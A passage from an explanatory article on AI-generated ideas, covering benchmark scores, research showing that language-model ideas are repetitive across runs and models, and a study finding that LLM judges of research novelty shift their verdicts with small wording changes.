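|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 9.61 | 2.31 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.74 | 3.40 |

On AlienBench, GPT-6 Astra scored less than half as much as a small open model on the simple request, but scored higher than it when asked for something different. A low score on the simple request therefore mostly shows what a model does by default. A high score doesn't necessarily show originality, because AlienBench compares creatures with Earth animals, and models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction, which already includes clouds of thinking gas.

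### Many ideas that are nearly the same

A model can do well in all these comparisons and still produce ideas that resemble one another, which is a serious weakness. In the first study by Si and colleagues, the system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 of them weren't near-duplicates. *Homogenizing effect of large language models on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), compared college admission essays and found that each additional human-written essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that on standard creativity tests, different models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did, so switching to another company's model doesn't solve the problem.

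These findings are compatible with high ratings for originality. Suppose 100 people each suggest a use for a brick and come up with 60 different uses, most of them dull, while a model asked 100 times gives only five different uses, all clever. Raters who see one answer at a time will prefer the model, but someone who wants many ideas to choose from would do better to ask the people.

Repetition also makes searching less effective. At one-in-a-thousand odds, 5,000 attempts are almost certain to produce a success, but only if the attempts are independent. If only 5% of them are distinct, as with Si's research ideas, there are 250 separate chances, and the probability of a success falls to about 22%. This is one reason FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups.

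It isn't clear how much of the sameness comes from training on text. A low temperature, or later training that rewards a particular kind of answer, would also make answers more alike.

### Why novelty is hard to score

Experts need a long time to read a research idea carefully and check whether anyone has had it before, so many developers of idea-generating systems ask a language model to judge the ideas. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested how reliable these judges are.

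They took papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and read the reviews for comments on originality. They counted a paper as "novel" only if its ratings were in the top tenth of its area, most of its reviewers had praised it as original, and none had called it unoriginal. One comparison group was papers with the opposite record. The other was ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model more than a year old, wrote in a single attempt each, without access to the literature. Six models then acted as judges, with instructions that varied slightly between runs.

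In some runs, a judge had to pick the more novel of two ideas. Adding one sentence to tell it that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without indicating which, could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. It could also shift the judge's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, sometimes to below chance.

In other runs, the judge saw one idea and had to say whether it was novel. The usual instructions included a warning not to give credit for trivial or incremental contributions. This is what happened when the researchers removed the warning and had the judges assess a mixture of human and model-written ideas (the scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas):

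| Judge | With the warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 |

The same change in wording helped some judges and hurt others, so nobody could have chosen the better wording in advance. Giving the judges related papers to read or more time to reason helped little. Two systems that other researchers had built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a prompt.

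The labels could be wrong, since the researchers assumed that every model-written idea was less novel than the human paper it was paired with. They had a computer science professor check 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which, including 25 that their best judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and didn't consider any of the model's ideas novel. The instability doesn't depend on the labels, because a judge that picks one idea and then the other from the same pair must be wrong once.

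The professor's verdict seems to contradict the reviewers in Si's first study, who found the model's ideas more novel than the people's. The difference is probably in the human ideas used for comparison. Si and colleagues asked people to come up with an idea for the study, and the participants said these ideas were about average for them. Sternlicht and colleagues compared the output of a single prompt with some of the most original papers of the year. A model's ideas can be more original than a researcher's average idea and still less original than the best work in the field.

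A judge has to compare an idea with everything published and decide how big a difference counts as new. People find both hard too, which is why Sternlicht and colleagues had to discard so many papers whose reviewers disagreed. An unstable judge is more harmful inside an automated system, which may use it to decide which of its own ideas to keep. A small change in the judge's instructions can then change both what the system proposes and whether its developers report that the proposals are novel.
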